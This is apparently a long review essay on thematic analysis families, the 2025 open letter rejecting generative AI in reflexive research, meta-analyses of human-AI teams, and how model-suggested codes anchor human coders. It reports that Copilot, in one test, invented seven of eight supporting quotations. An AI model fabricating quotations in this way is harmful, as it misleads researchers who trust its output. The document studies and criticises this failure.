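The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published a guide to thematic analysis in 2006 that researchers had cited more than 190,000 times by March 2024. Their paper *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* sorts thematic analysis methods into three families: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive. They present this grouping as their own view and accept that the inventors of other methods might not recognise it.

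Coding reliability methods treat coding as a kind of measurement. Researchers choose their themes early, sometimes before they have read much of the data, and write a codebook that defines each code and explains when to apply it. Two or more people then code the same passages independently, and the result is considered good if they agree. Some researchers prefer coders who don't know the research question, so that the coders' expectations can't influence their work.

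Codebook methods also use a structured list of codes, but mainly to organise the work. One of them, framework analysis, began in British social policy research in the 1980s. Team members often code different portions of the data to meet a deadline, and in some versions they can add or refine themes as they go. They don't usually measure agreement between coders. A good result is often a clear summary that practitioners can act on.

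Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own method, has no codebook. The researcher reads the data repeatedly, codes it freely and develops themes from her codes. She also examines how her background and assumptions affect her reading. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke praise a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong in which the researcher, Ho, drew on his own experience of hiring helpers and working as a junior nurse to wonder what his participants had left unsaid. A good result in this family of methods is an interpretation that nobody could have written down before the analysis.

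The families also differ in what counts as a theme. In a coding reliability study, a theme might be the barriers that African heritage women face in getting help for postnatal depression, with a list of everything participants mentioned. Braun and Clarke call this a topic summary. A reflexive theme must have a meaning that runs through the accounts. A hypothetical example is a fear that asking for help would mark a woman as an unfit mother.

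### Why agreement matters in only one of them

Suppose two people each decide whether 100 passages express stigma. Both say yes to 20 passages and no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree 80% of the time. But each said yes to 30 passages, so they would agree on about 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

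A coding reliability researcher might respond by tightening the definition of stigma until the coders agreed more often. This makes sense if each passage either meets the definition or doesn't, because every disagreement then means one coder has made a mistake.

In reflexive analysis, two coders could interpret the same passage differently and both be right. Someone who has lived with a mental illness may hear shame in a joke that a colleague takes at face value. Making them agree would lose whatever the first coder's experience helped her notice. Braun and Clarke therefore call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand proof of reliable coding in reflexive work, and they don't think good work requires a team.

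A reflexive researcher can still do poor work, for example by misquoting people or ignoring passages that contradict her interpretation. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, examined 31 published papers that cited their work and criticised several practices, including presenting topic summaries as reflexive themes. But since two good analyses of the same interviews can differ, counting how many of a model's themes match a human's is not a valid way to grade them.

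### The open letter

In 2025 Braun and Clarke joined Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine in writing an open letter to the journal *Qualitative Inquiry*. According to its abstract, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, speak for 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They call generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", in a passage quoted by Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. They give several reasons:

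- Models cannot make meaning. As Goh reports the argument, they work by statistical prediction and don't understand language.
- Research about people's lives is human work, which people should do.
- AI harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content, according to the summary by Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. The signatories accept that this objection is more ethical than methodological, but consider it connected to the others.
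- Reflexive methods require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so using a model is inconsistent with the method.

The first reason depends on what understanding is, which is disputed, and a researcher might find a suggestion useful even if its source understood nothing. The environmental and labour objections apply to legal briefs and program code as much as to interviews, and how strong they are depends on which model someone uses and how much.

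The last reason has the clearest consequence for human review. Suppose a model reads 30 interviews and proposes six themes with supporting quotations. A researcher can confirm that every quotation is real and every theme is plausible, but she still won't know what she would have noticed by reading all 30 interviews, or how her own assumptions would have affected her reading. To find out, she would have to read and code the interviews herself, and the model would then have saved her very little work. Better models wouldn't change this. Some participants in the workshop run by Ornelas and colleagues defended manual coding for a similar reason.

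I think this argument succeeds against review as a replacement for analysis, but it has limits.

 

This argument shows that a study built on a model's themes isn't reflexive analysis, but not that its findings are worse. A reader who only wants useful findings may not care what the method is called. The argument also doesn't justify banning models from every phase of the research. A researcher who codes all the interviews by hand, develops her themes and then asks a model for passages that contradict them has still done all the work herself. To rule this out, the signatories need one of their other reasons, or evidence that seeing the model's answer would distort her judgement, which anchoring experiments can test.

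### Replies to the letter

Some critics go further than the letter. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* that generative AI is not methodologically valid in qualitative research, and they don't limit the claim to reflexive work. Jowsey and colleagues, by contrast, accept that software can handle word-counting methods such as content analysis.

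De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, calls the letter's case metaphysical. He would rather ask something researchers can test, namely whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Jowsey had led one such test, in which Microsoft's Copilot attempted thematic analyses of five existing datasets. One dataset, about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, contained material from 12 parents and 21 practitioners. For this dataset, Copilot produced eight themes, none of them about the practitioners, and invented seven of the eight quotations it supplied.

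De Paoli blames the researchers' procedure, in which they gave Copilot the whole dataset and asked for every phase of the analysis in a single prompt. He ran the same data through another model, GPT-4o, one interview and one phase at a time. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners, several of which resembled themes in the original study. When he analysed both groups together, the model extracted 273 quotations, and he found 20 of them in the original article.

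So the first failure wasn't inevitable, though De Paoli changed both the model and the procedure and can't show which mattered more. He also matched the themes himself, mostly from their labels. He asked for 14 sub-themes, but his table lists 16, one of them under two different themes, so the output still needed checking. The original researchers had used two coders and a thematic framework, which sounds more like codebook analysis than reflexive analysis, so his result has little bearing on the letter's main target.

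Goh, who runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, argues that a model can prompt researchers to be reflexive without being reflexive itself. He cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. As a reader commented under his article, that figure is irrelevant to reflexive work. One disagreement supports his argument better. The model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, which the analysts had dismissed, and the difference made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. But the analysts had already formed a judgement to compare with the model's, which a researcher who starts from the model's codes has not done.

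Goh also points out that, without AI, the classroom study would have occupied two research assistants for most of an academic year. If researchers must do everything by hand, many people's experiences may go unstudied. This is a good reason to use models on large collections, but it doesn't justify calling the result reflexive.

Several academic replies in *Qualitative Inquiry* defend some use of models in reflexive research. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Positions*, 2026) warn that rejecting the technology entirely could stop methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (*Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*) object that generative AI is not a single method, since researchers can configure many of the models for their own purposes. Greenhalgh (*Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*) shares the signatories' concerns about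 meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify a complete ban. She distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person, and the second category would probably include the researcher who uses a model to look for contradicting passages after doing her own coding.

Others accept much of the objection for reflexive work but see a role for models elsewhere. Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of health research, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, that AI can support the early stages of analysis but can't replace interpretation and reflexivity. The case for using models is stronger in codebook analysis, where team members already rely on passages their colleagues coded, so no one person has to engage with all the data. Reviewers can also check each passage against a definition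 in the codebook. However, codebook researchers generally still value the analyst's own perspective, so the objection still partly applies.

### DeTAILS, a tool that keeps the researcher involved

Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025), in *DeTAILS*, tried to build the researcher's judgement into the software. Their program analyses posts from the discussion site Reddit in six steps, loosely based on Braun and Clarke's:

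| Step | What the software does | What the researcher does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background research | Suggests and defines relevant concepts | Supplies research questions and papers, then selects concepts and edits definitions |
| Loading data | Imports the posts | Chooses and filters them |
| Coding | Codes a sample, drafts a codebook and applies it to the remaining posts | Edits the codes and the codebook, and can correct individual posts |
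| Reviewing codes | Groups similar codes | Moves, renames or deletes groups, or requests another attempt |
| Generating themes | Groups the codes into themes | Moves codes, and merges, renames or creates themes |
| Report | Exports codes, quotations and explanations | Writes up the findings |

The software also discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the original post, which would have removed Copilot's inventions.

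Sharma and colleagues tested the program with 18 qualitative researchers, six of whom had less than a year's experience of thematic analysis. Each analysed 30 Reddit discussions in a session of about two hours. They rated the program's usefulness at 4.21 out of 5 and their workload at 26.3 out of 100. The analysis took them about 33 minutes. The paper compares this with seven to eight hours by hand, but nobody in the study did the work by hand. One participant said she would probably spend a week checking the output before using it in a study.

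The researchers also measured how closely the model's output matched what participants had after editing it. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's suggestions that the participant kept) with recall (the share of the final items that the model had suggested):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a simplified example, a model proposes 20 codes, and a researcher deletes two and adds four. Precision is 18/20, recall is 18/22, and F1 is about 0.86. If the researcher had approved all 20 codes without reading them, F1 would be 1, the highest possible score.

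The average was 0.86 for the suggested concepts, 0.90 for the initial coding and 0.97 for the coding of the remaining posts. For the themes it was 1.00 for every participant, so by this measure none of the 18 changed the model's themes. All the earlier work in reflexive analysis serves to develop the themes, so this is where one would least expect a researcher to change nothing. The themes may have been excellent, or the participants may have been tired or anchored by what they saw. The study doesn't show which, because nobody developed themes without the model.

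For reflexive work, DeTAILS answers only part of the objection. The researcher can edit at nearly every step, but the model still reads the data first and she responds to its reading. Sharma and colleagues largely concede this. They found that participants tended to question the model's suggestions instead of their own assumptions, and they describe the workflow as closer to codebook analysis. They also analysed their own interviews with the participants by hand. One participant wanted to do some of the initial coding himself before letting the model add to it, which would answer more of the objection.

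DeTAILS is a better answer for codebook work, where a researcher can compare each code with its definition and the quotation attached to it. Even there, the study doesn't show that the coding was accurate. Automatic quotation checks won't catch a real quotation placed under the wrong code, a problem one participant noticed, or a relevant post the model missed. A second team could look for both problems by applying the same codebook by hand, without seeing the model's codes, and comparing the results.

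## Whether people and models together beat either alone

The researchers who signed the open letter want to keep the model out of the work. Others argue that when a model does a task better than its reviewer, it should work alone, because the reviewer's corrections will introduce more errors than they fix.

### The argument for letting the model work alone

In an August 2026 essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect AI alone to do better than doctors at mental tasks such as diagnosing illnesses and choosing tests, whether or not the doctors use AI. They write that keeping people in the loop to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

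*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two explanations from Emanuel and his co-authors. Experts tend to override an algorithm's advice even when told that the algorithm is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators' skills, but she wanted to give operators more practice, whereas Emanuel and his co-authors would let AI do some tasks without doctors. They also point to chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs.

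In one of their examples, which epocrates summarises, GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while doctors who used it reached 76%. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

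Their claim that reviewers make things worse relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools experiments from many fields.

### What the pooled experiments found

The experiments measure performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

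The 2024 analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI. AutoAnalysis, by the same researchers and dated 26 October 2026, covers only generative AI. The two sets of studies hardly overlap. Each effect size in the table is one comparison, and an experiment can contain several. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis (2026) |
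| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses therefore found augmentation but no synergy on average. The shortfall looks larger for generative AI, but the intervals overlap. The shortfall also shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues flagged as outliers. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

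AI agents did most of the work for AutoAnalysis. One agent screened the abstracts of 15,495 records and passed on 2,403 papers. Another read the full texts it could find, kept 420 papers and extracted their results. The researchers set the criteria in advance and audited 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction). They call this audit a sanity check and don't report how many errors they found.

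A model from a different company then audited its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but finding no errors in a random sample of 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all the papers, and two models can make the same mistake. The similarity to the 2024 results, which the researchers collected themselves, is perhaps better evidence that the agents did not go badly wrong.

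### Which party is stronger

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows this difference. The AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

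Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement becomes harder as the model's lead over the person grows. Suppose a person gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a model gets 90% right, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 34 on average, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will average 80 right answers, 10 fewer than the model alone. The pair will beat the model only if the person corrects more of its answers in the 7 disagreements where it is wrong than they overturn in the 27 where it is right. If the model improves to 99%, the person will be right in only about one disagreement in 43.

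She can still help if she can tell which disagreements those are. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases, after an example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that synergy depends on whether each party can correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI can discourage people from correcting it. But synergy could survive some automation bias if people and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

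AutoAnalysis found that people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. This fits the 2024 result, because a person working with a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, as in the earlier 100-question example.

### Other features of the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at the type of task, how people and models shared it, and who took part. In the table, a negative figure for synergy means a shortfall.

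| Feature | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision or creation task | Synergy of −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creation | AI outperformed people in decisions, but the two were similar in creation |
| Division of labour | No significant difference | More augmentation and a better result for synergy |
| AI explains its output | No significant difference | More augmentation |
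| Participants are crowdworkers | No significant difference | Less augmentation |

In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a summary. The 2024 result for creation tasks rests on 34 effect sizes and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it looks promising for people who draft with a model. Results may also be better for creation tasks simply because AI has a smaller lead over people in them.

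Much depends on what counts as good performance, because measuring only quality can miss other losses. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, ran an experiment with 486 people who developed ideas with a language model. When the model rewrote the ideas by itself, their quality rose substantially, but they became less diverse and people felt less ownership of them. When the model only made suggestions or asked questions, quality still rose, without those losses.

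The evidence on division of labour was very thin in 2024, with only four effect sizes from three experiments:

- Physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on features of a patient's case, and the system then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the system alone.
- An image classifier kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and passed on the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the classifier alone.
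- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. These scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote unaided (5.8).

The third arrangement is the closest to ordinary human review, and it was the only one that didn't produce synergy. In the first two, people and models either contributed something the other lacked or worked on different cases. Three experiments can't establish that this difference explains the results, but AutoAnalysis also links dividing the work to better performance, which gives some support to designs that split a task between people and models.

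The other two features are harder to interpret. Explanations may have become more useful now that models can write them in ordinary language, or the experiments that included them may have differed in some other way. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, may try less hard than other participants or know less about the subject. If so, experiments with them could understate how much a professional gains from a model.

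Vaccaro and colleagues describe the AutoAnalysis comparisons as exploratory. They tested each feature separately, although the features overlap, and didn't correct for the number of tests. If researchers test 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy (p = 0.031) could be due to chance in this way.

### Whether to remove the reviewer

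The average shortfall doesn't show that the model would do better alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI pair with whichever party did better in that experiment, which was the person in 121 of the 370 comparisons. When they compared every pair with the AI alone, the pair did slightly better on average (g = 0.30), although the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. The researchers reject the conclusion that combining people and AI is a bad idea.

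The case for removing the reviewer is much stronger where the model is known to outperform the reviewer. But an organisation has to establish this for its own work, which requires cases with known answers. A law firm could assemble such cases to test how well a model finds relevant precedents. A reflexive researcher has no correct set of themes to test a model against, so neither meta-analysis can settle the dispute over the open letter.

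AutoAnalysis gives limited guidance about any particular job. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include the model working alone, and those experiments may not resemble the rest. More than 90% of the variation among its results reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. A bank that reviews financial plans could therefore see a result very different from the average.

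The analysis also excludes preprints and other work that has not passed peer review. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably tested models weaker than today's. This may favour the argument made by Emanuel and his co-authors, because a newer model is more likely to outperform the person reviewing its work.

Reviewers may still be useful as models improve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when a person and an AI rely on some of the same information. If the person mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation, she counts that information twice, and a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with her. If she could use only what the AI adds to her own knowledge, she would always improve the result. Real reviewers won't do this perfectly, but training or a better interface might bring them closer.

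Someone can also combine people's and models' answers without having either review the other's work. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that pooled independent diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat individual doctors, individual models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models, because doctors and models tended to miss different things. The study simulated these groups using diagnoses that doctors had already submitted, so it shows what their knowledge could add but not how they would respond to a model's answer.

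Reviews of clinical studies are also inconclusive. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered only language models and found ten eligible studies. In those that tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on its performance. The review's estimate of the pair's diagnostic accuracy relative to clinicians alone was too imprecise to rule out either a large loss or a large gain.

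The meta-analyses are better evidence about reviews that depend on a second opinion than about checks against an outside source. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has little besides her own judgement to compare with the AI's, whereas a lawyer can look up a cited case.

Average accuracy can also hide rare, serious errors, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as a reason to keep people involved even when AI is more accurate. Suppose a model working alone on 1,000 documents makes 50 small errors, which take an hour each to fix, and two serious ones, which take 100 hours each. Fixing them all takes 250 hours. A reviewer who catches one serious error but introduces 20 small ones raises the number of errors from 52 to 71, but cuts the time needed to fix them to 170 hours. Her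 review saves time overall if she spends less than about five minutes on each document.

Higher scores also don't always lead to better results for the people affected. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial shows why an organisation should measure what happens to patients or clients before it removes the reviewer, although it didn't test AI working alone.

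The meta-analyses don't measure accountability, so they neither support nor weaken it as an argument for human review. In medicine, the question of who would be liable for an AI's errors remains largely unaddressed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

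## Whether researchers judge independently after seeing a model's codes

Most of the pooled experiments scored people against correct answers. When a qualitative coding task has no correct answers, an experimenter can instead test whether reviewers would have chosen the same codes without seeing the model's. This test requires a comparison group that codes without the model, which the DeTAILS study lacked.

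### An experiment with 410 crowdworkers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid crowdworkers to code excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset came from small-group discussions in New York in 2022 about health resources and COVID-19 vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 codes for it, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". A partial replication used conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, with 41 codes. The researchers sampled 200 excerpts from each dataset, and about five people coded each excerpt in each version of the task. Altogether, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations.

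A control group saw the excerpts without suggestions. Other groups also saw codes that GPT-4 had suggested, in one of three forms:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags";
- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- highlighting on the suggested codes in the form that participants filled in.

One more group saw plain-text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Each person took part in only one version.

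| Dataset | Suggestions | Average seconds per excerpt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, text | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, text that mentions AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, text | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, text | 84.4 |

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make people faster, but they didn't. However, everyone who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. Answering it could plausibly account for the whole 12-second gap for the highlighted version, but probably not the 37-second gap for Llama. People may also have needed time to read the suggestions and compare them with the excerpt.

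On the New York data, participants with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. The researchers had mixed two comprehension checks into each person's excerpts. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between the groups. But the checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed, so they could catch someone who wasn't reading but probably not someone who accepted debatable codes too easily.

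### How the suggestions changed the codes

For each excerpt, the researchers kept the codes that at least three of the five people had applied. In the control group, which did not see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities applied 40% of the codes it had suggested for the New York data. Among people who saw the suggestions, majorities applied 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format. All five people applied a suggested code 8% of the time in the control group and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it. People found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not AI was mentioned.

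Majority voting can make a model's suggestion seem to influence each person more than it does. Suppose each of five people independently has a 45% chance of applying a certain code. A majority will apply it 41% of the time. If the model's suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will apply it 84% of the time. The majority's rate more than doubles, although each person still rejects the suggestion 30% of the time.

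A change of this size can alter a study's conclusions. In the control group, "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times, the fewest of any personal motive for decisions about vaccination. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, it appeared 19 times and tied for second place. A health department might plan quite different campaigns depending on which result it used.

The experiment can't show which result is better. Crowdworkers working alone had only low to moderate agreement with one another, and someone choosing from 20 codes can easily overlook one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' characteristics from what they say, the model caught a sign that a speaker was vegetarian, an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that annotators had missed. Annotators on that project saw the model's answers only after giving their own, to avoid anchoring.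 Some of the 15 additional occurrences in the New York data may also be correct, but someone would have to judge them without knowing where they came from.

### How assisted codes inflate a model's score

Researchers often test a model by comparing its codes with a reference set made by people. If those people have seen the model's codes, the test becomes partly circular:

1. The model codes the passages.
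2. Reviewers look at its codes and correct them.
3. The corrected codes become the reference set.
4. Researchers score the model's original codes against that set.

The model gets credit in the last step for every code that reviewers accepted only because they had seen it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 passages, people working alone apply a single code to 20 passages and the model applies it to 30, with 10 passages in common. A second group reviews the model's work, accepts 24 of its 30 choices, and adds 4 passages that it left out.

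| | People work alone | People review the model's codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages in the reference set | 20 | 28 |
| Passages the model chose | 30 | 30 |
| Passages in common | 10 | 24 |
| Precision | 33% | 80% |
| Recall | 50% | 86% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The model's score is 0.40 against the codes of people working alone and 0.83 against those of reviewers who had seen its codes, although the model's codes are the same in both comparisons. The reviewers changed its decision on 10 passages and accepted 14 extra passages that people working alone had not chosen. The scores don't show whether those 14 were oversights by the people working alone or wrong but plausible choices by the model. If they were oversights, 0.83 may be nearer the truth, but if the model was wrong, 0.40 is probably nearer.

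Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect on the New York data. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's codes and 0.79 against the codes of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was for a code about community organisations providing health education and support, where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Using another model as the reference may not solve the problem. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's codes, so the two models' codes agreed more with each other than with the control group's.

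The same distortion can affect measures of agreement between coders. If two reviewers each reject 3 of the model's 30 choices at random, without reading the passages, and add nothing, they will agree on at least 94 of the 100 passages, and Cohen's kappa will be at least 0.85. That result would mislead a researcher who treats agreement as proof of careful coding. To avoid both problems, a team needs people to code at least a random sample of passages without seeing the model's codes.

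### Whether experts anchor less

Trained researchers can also be swayed by a model's suggestions, though perhaps less readily than crowdworkers. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested four policy experts on interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics from an agreed list of 20 to the paragraphs of two interviews, one with GPT-4's assignments in view and one without. Average agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. The model's measured precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4%, so a reference set can be biased toward the model even when experts produce it.

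Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got much faster, going from 96 words a minute to 225, an increase of 133.5%. These figures exclude one expert who was interrupted, and the increase would be about 64% if that person were included.

The four experts differed greatly, which the averages don't show. One expert's agreement with the model rose from 0.29 to 0.84. Another's barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.62, although this expert's speed rose from 87 to 330 words a minute. These comparisons are rough because each expert's two interviews were different, but they suggest that working faster with a model doesn't always mean deferring to it more. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the overall rise in agreement. However, their test treats each paragraph as separate evidence, even though all the paragraphs came from the same four people, so it provides little evidence about how experts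 in general would behave.

Some evidence suggests that anchoring is weaker on simpler tasks. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the sentiment and emotions in short texts. Their agreement with the model was 70% to 80% when they could see its labels and only slightly lower when they couldn't. Working without the labels took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. That seems reasonable for this task, although two annotators are too few to rule out a moderate anchoring effect.

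Experts also find ambiguous texts harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts dropped from 93% to 60% on texts that language models disagreed about. If a model's suggestions influence people most when they are unsure, expertise may offer the least protection against that influence on these texts.

Two small studies from 2026 observed trained researchers more closely. Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, asked four researchers, two of them novices, to code a five-page interview by hand and then again with a model running on a local computer. The researchers trusted the model more to find relevant excerpts than to label them. They noticed that it picked out eight excerpts but assigned codes to ten, and that it often included a speaker's opening claim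 but left out the example that came later. They could compare the model's codes with their own because they had just coded the interview themselves.

In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (Nyaaba, Min and colleagues, 2026), three experienced researchers started from codes that GPT-4 Turbo had generated. They reworded, deleted and rejected codes, added new ones and wrote comments. Many of their changes corrected codes that were too literal a reading of what an interviewee said or left out the emotional context.

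These researchers edited heavily and clearly didn't just approve whatever they saw, but the model's codes could still have anchored them. Someone who rewords a code has still accepted that the passage deserves one and that the model's idea is a sensible starting point. Neither study had a comparison group or measured how far the final codes differed from what the researchers would have produced alone. The best evidence on anchoring among experts therefore still comes from four people using a 2024 model.

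### What the model's codes leave out

Anchoring matters more if the model's codes differ from the ones people would have written. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model coding of interviews with 99 healthcare workers who had been through a stressful virtual-reality simulation. Human researchers did one analysis and GPT-4o did two, one with ordinary instructions and one in which it could also consult Braun and Clarke's guide to thematic analysis. The three analyses were separate, and nobody reviewed the model's codes before the comparison.

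| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed codes | 65 | 22 | 22 |
| Excerpts from 20 interviews | 428 | 417 | 251 |
| Average words per excerpt | 50 | 22 | 18 |
| Themes | 9 | 6 | 6 |

People and the plain version of GPT-4o had similar totals but often chose different passages. Of the 428 excerpts that people chose, 190 (44%) appeared in neither version's selection, and a third of the human themes appeared in neither of the model's analyses. The human analyses focused more on emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the model's focused more on systems and procedures. Giving the model the guide made its selection of excerpts worse.

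The human analysis took about 110 hours and cost roughly 3,600 Canadian dollars, compared with 40 hours and 1,270 dollars for the two model analyses together. The abstract seems to report a kappa of 0.84 for the model, but according to the methods section this figure measures agreement between the two human coders.

Parkington and colleagues used the human analysis as their benchmark, so they can show that the model's analysis was different but not that it was worse. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) asked four experts to compare human and model codes without knowing who had written which. The codes covered 24 segments from interviews about software engineers' well-being. The experts preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%). Much of that lead came from one evaluator, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23. The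 other three chose them 38 times out of 72 (53%).

The evaluators then scored another set of model codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The lowest average, 2.59, was for balancing surface meaning with deeper meaning. This may be partly because the researchers had asked the model for "semantic" codes, which describe what people explicitly said. They had also included their scoring guide's description of an excellent code in the prompt, which probably helped the model on other criteria.

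The model's explanations of why it had chosen each segment received the highest average, 3.21. The evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could hide a weak code. A reviewer who reads the explanation alongside the code could be misled in the same way. Three of the experts also scored the most promising of five sets of themes. They rated most of its nine themes well but thought the analysis was too fragmented, and suggested merging one theme into another that it overlapped.

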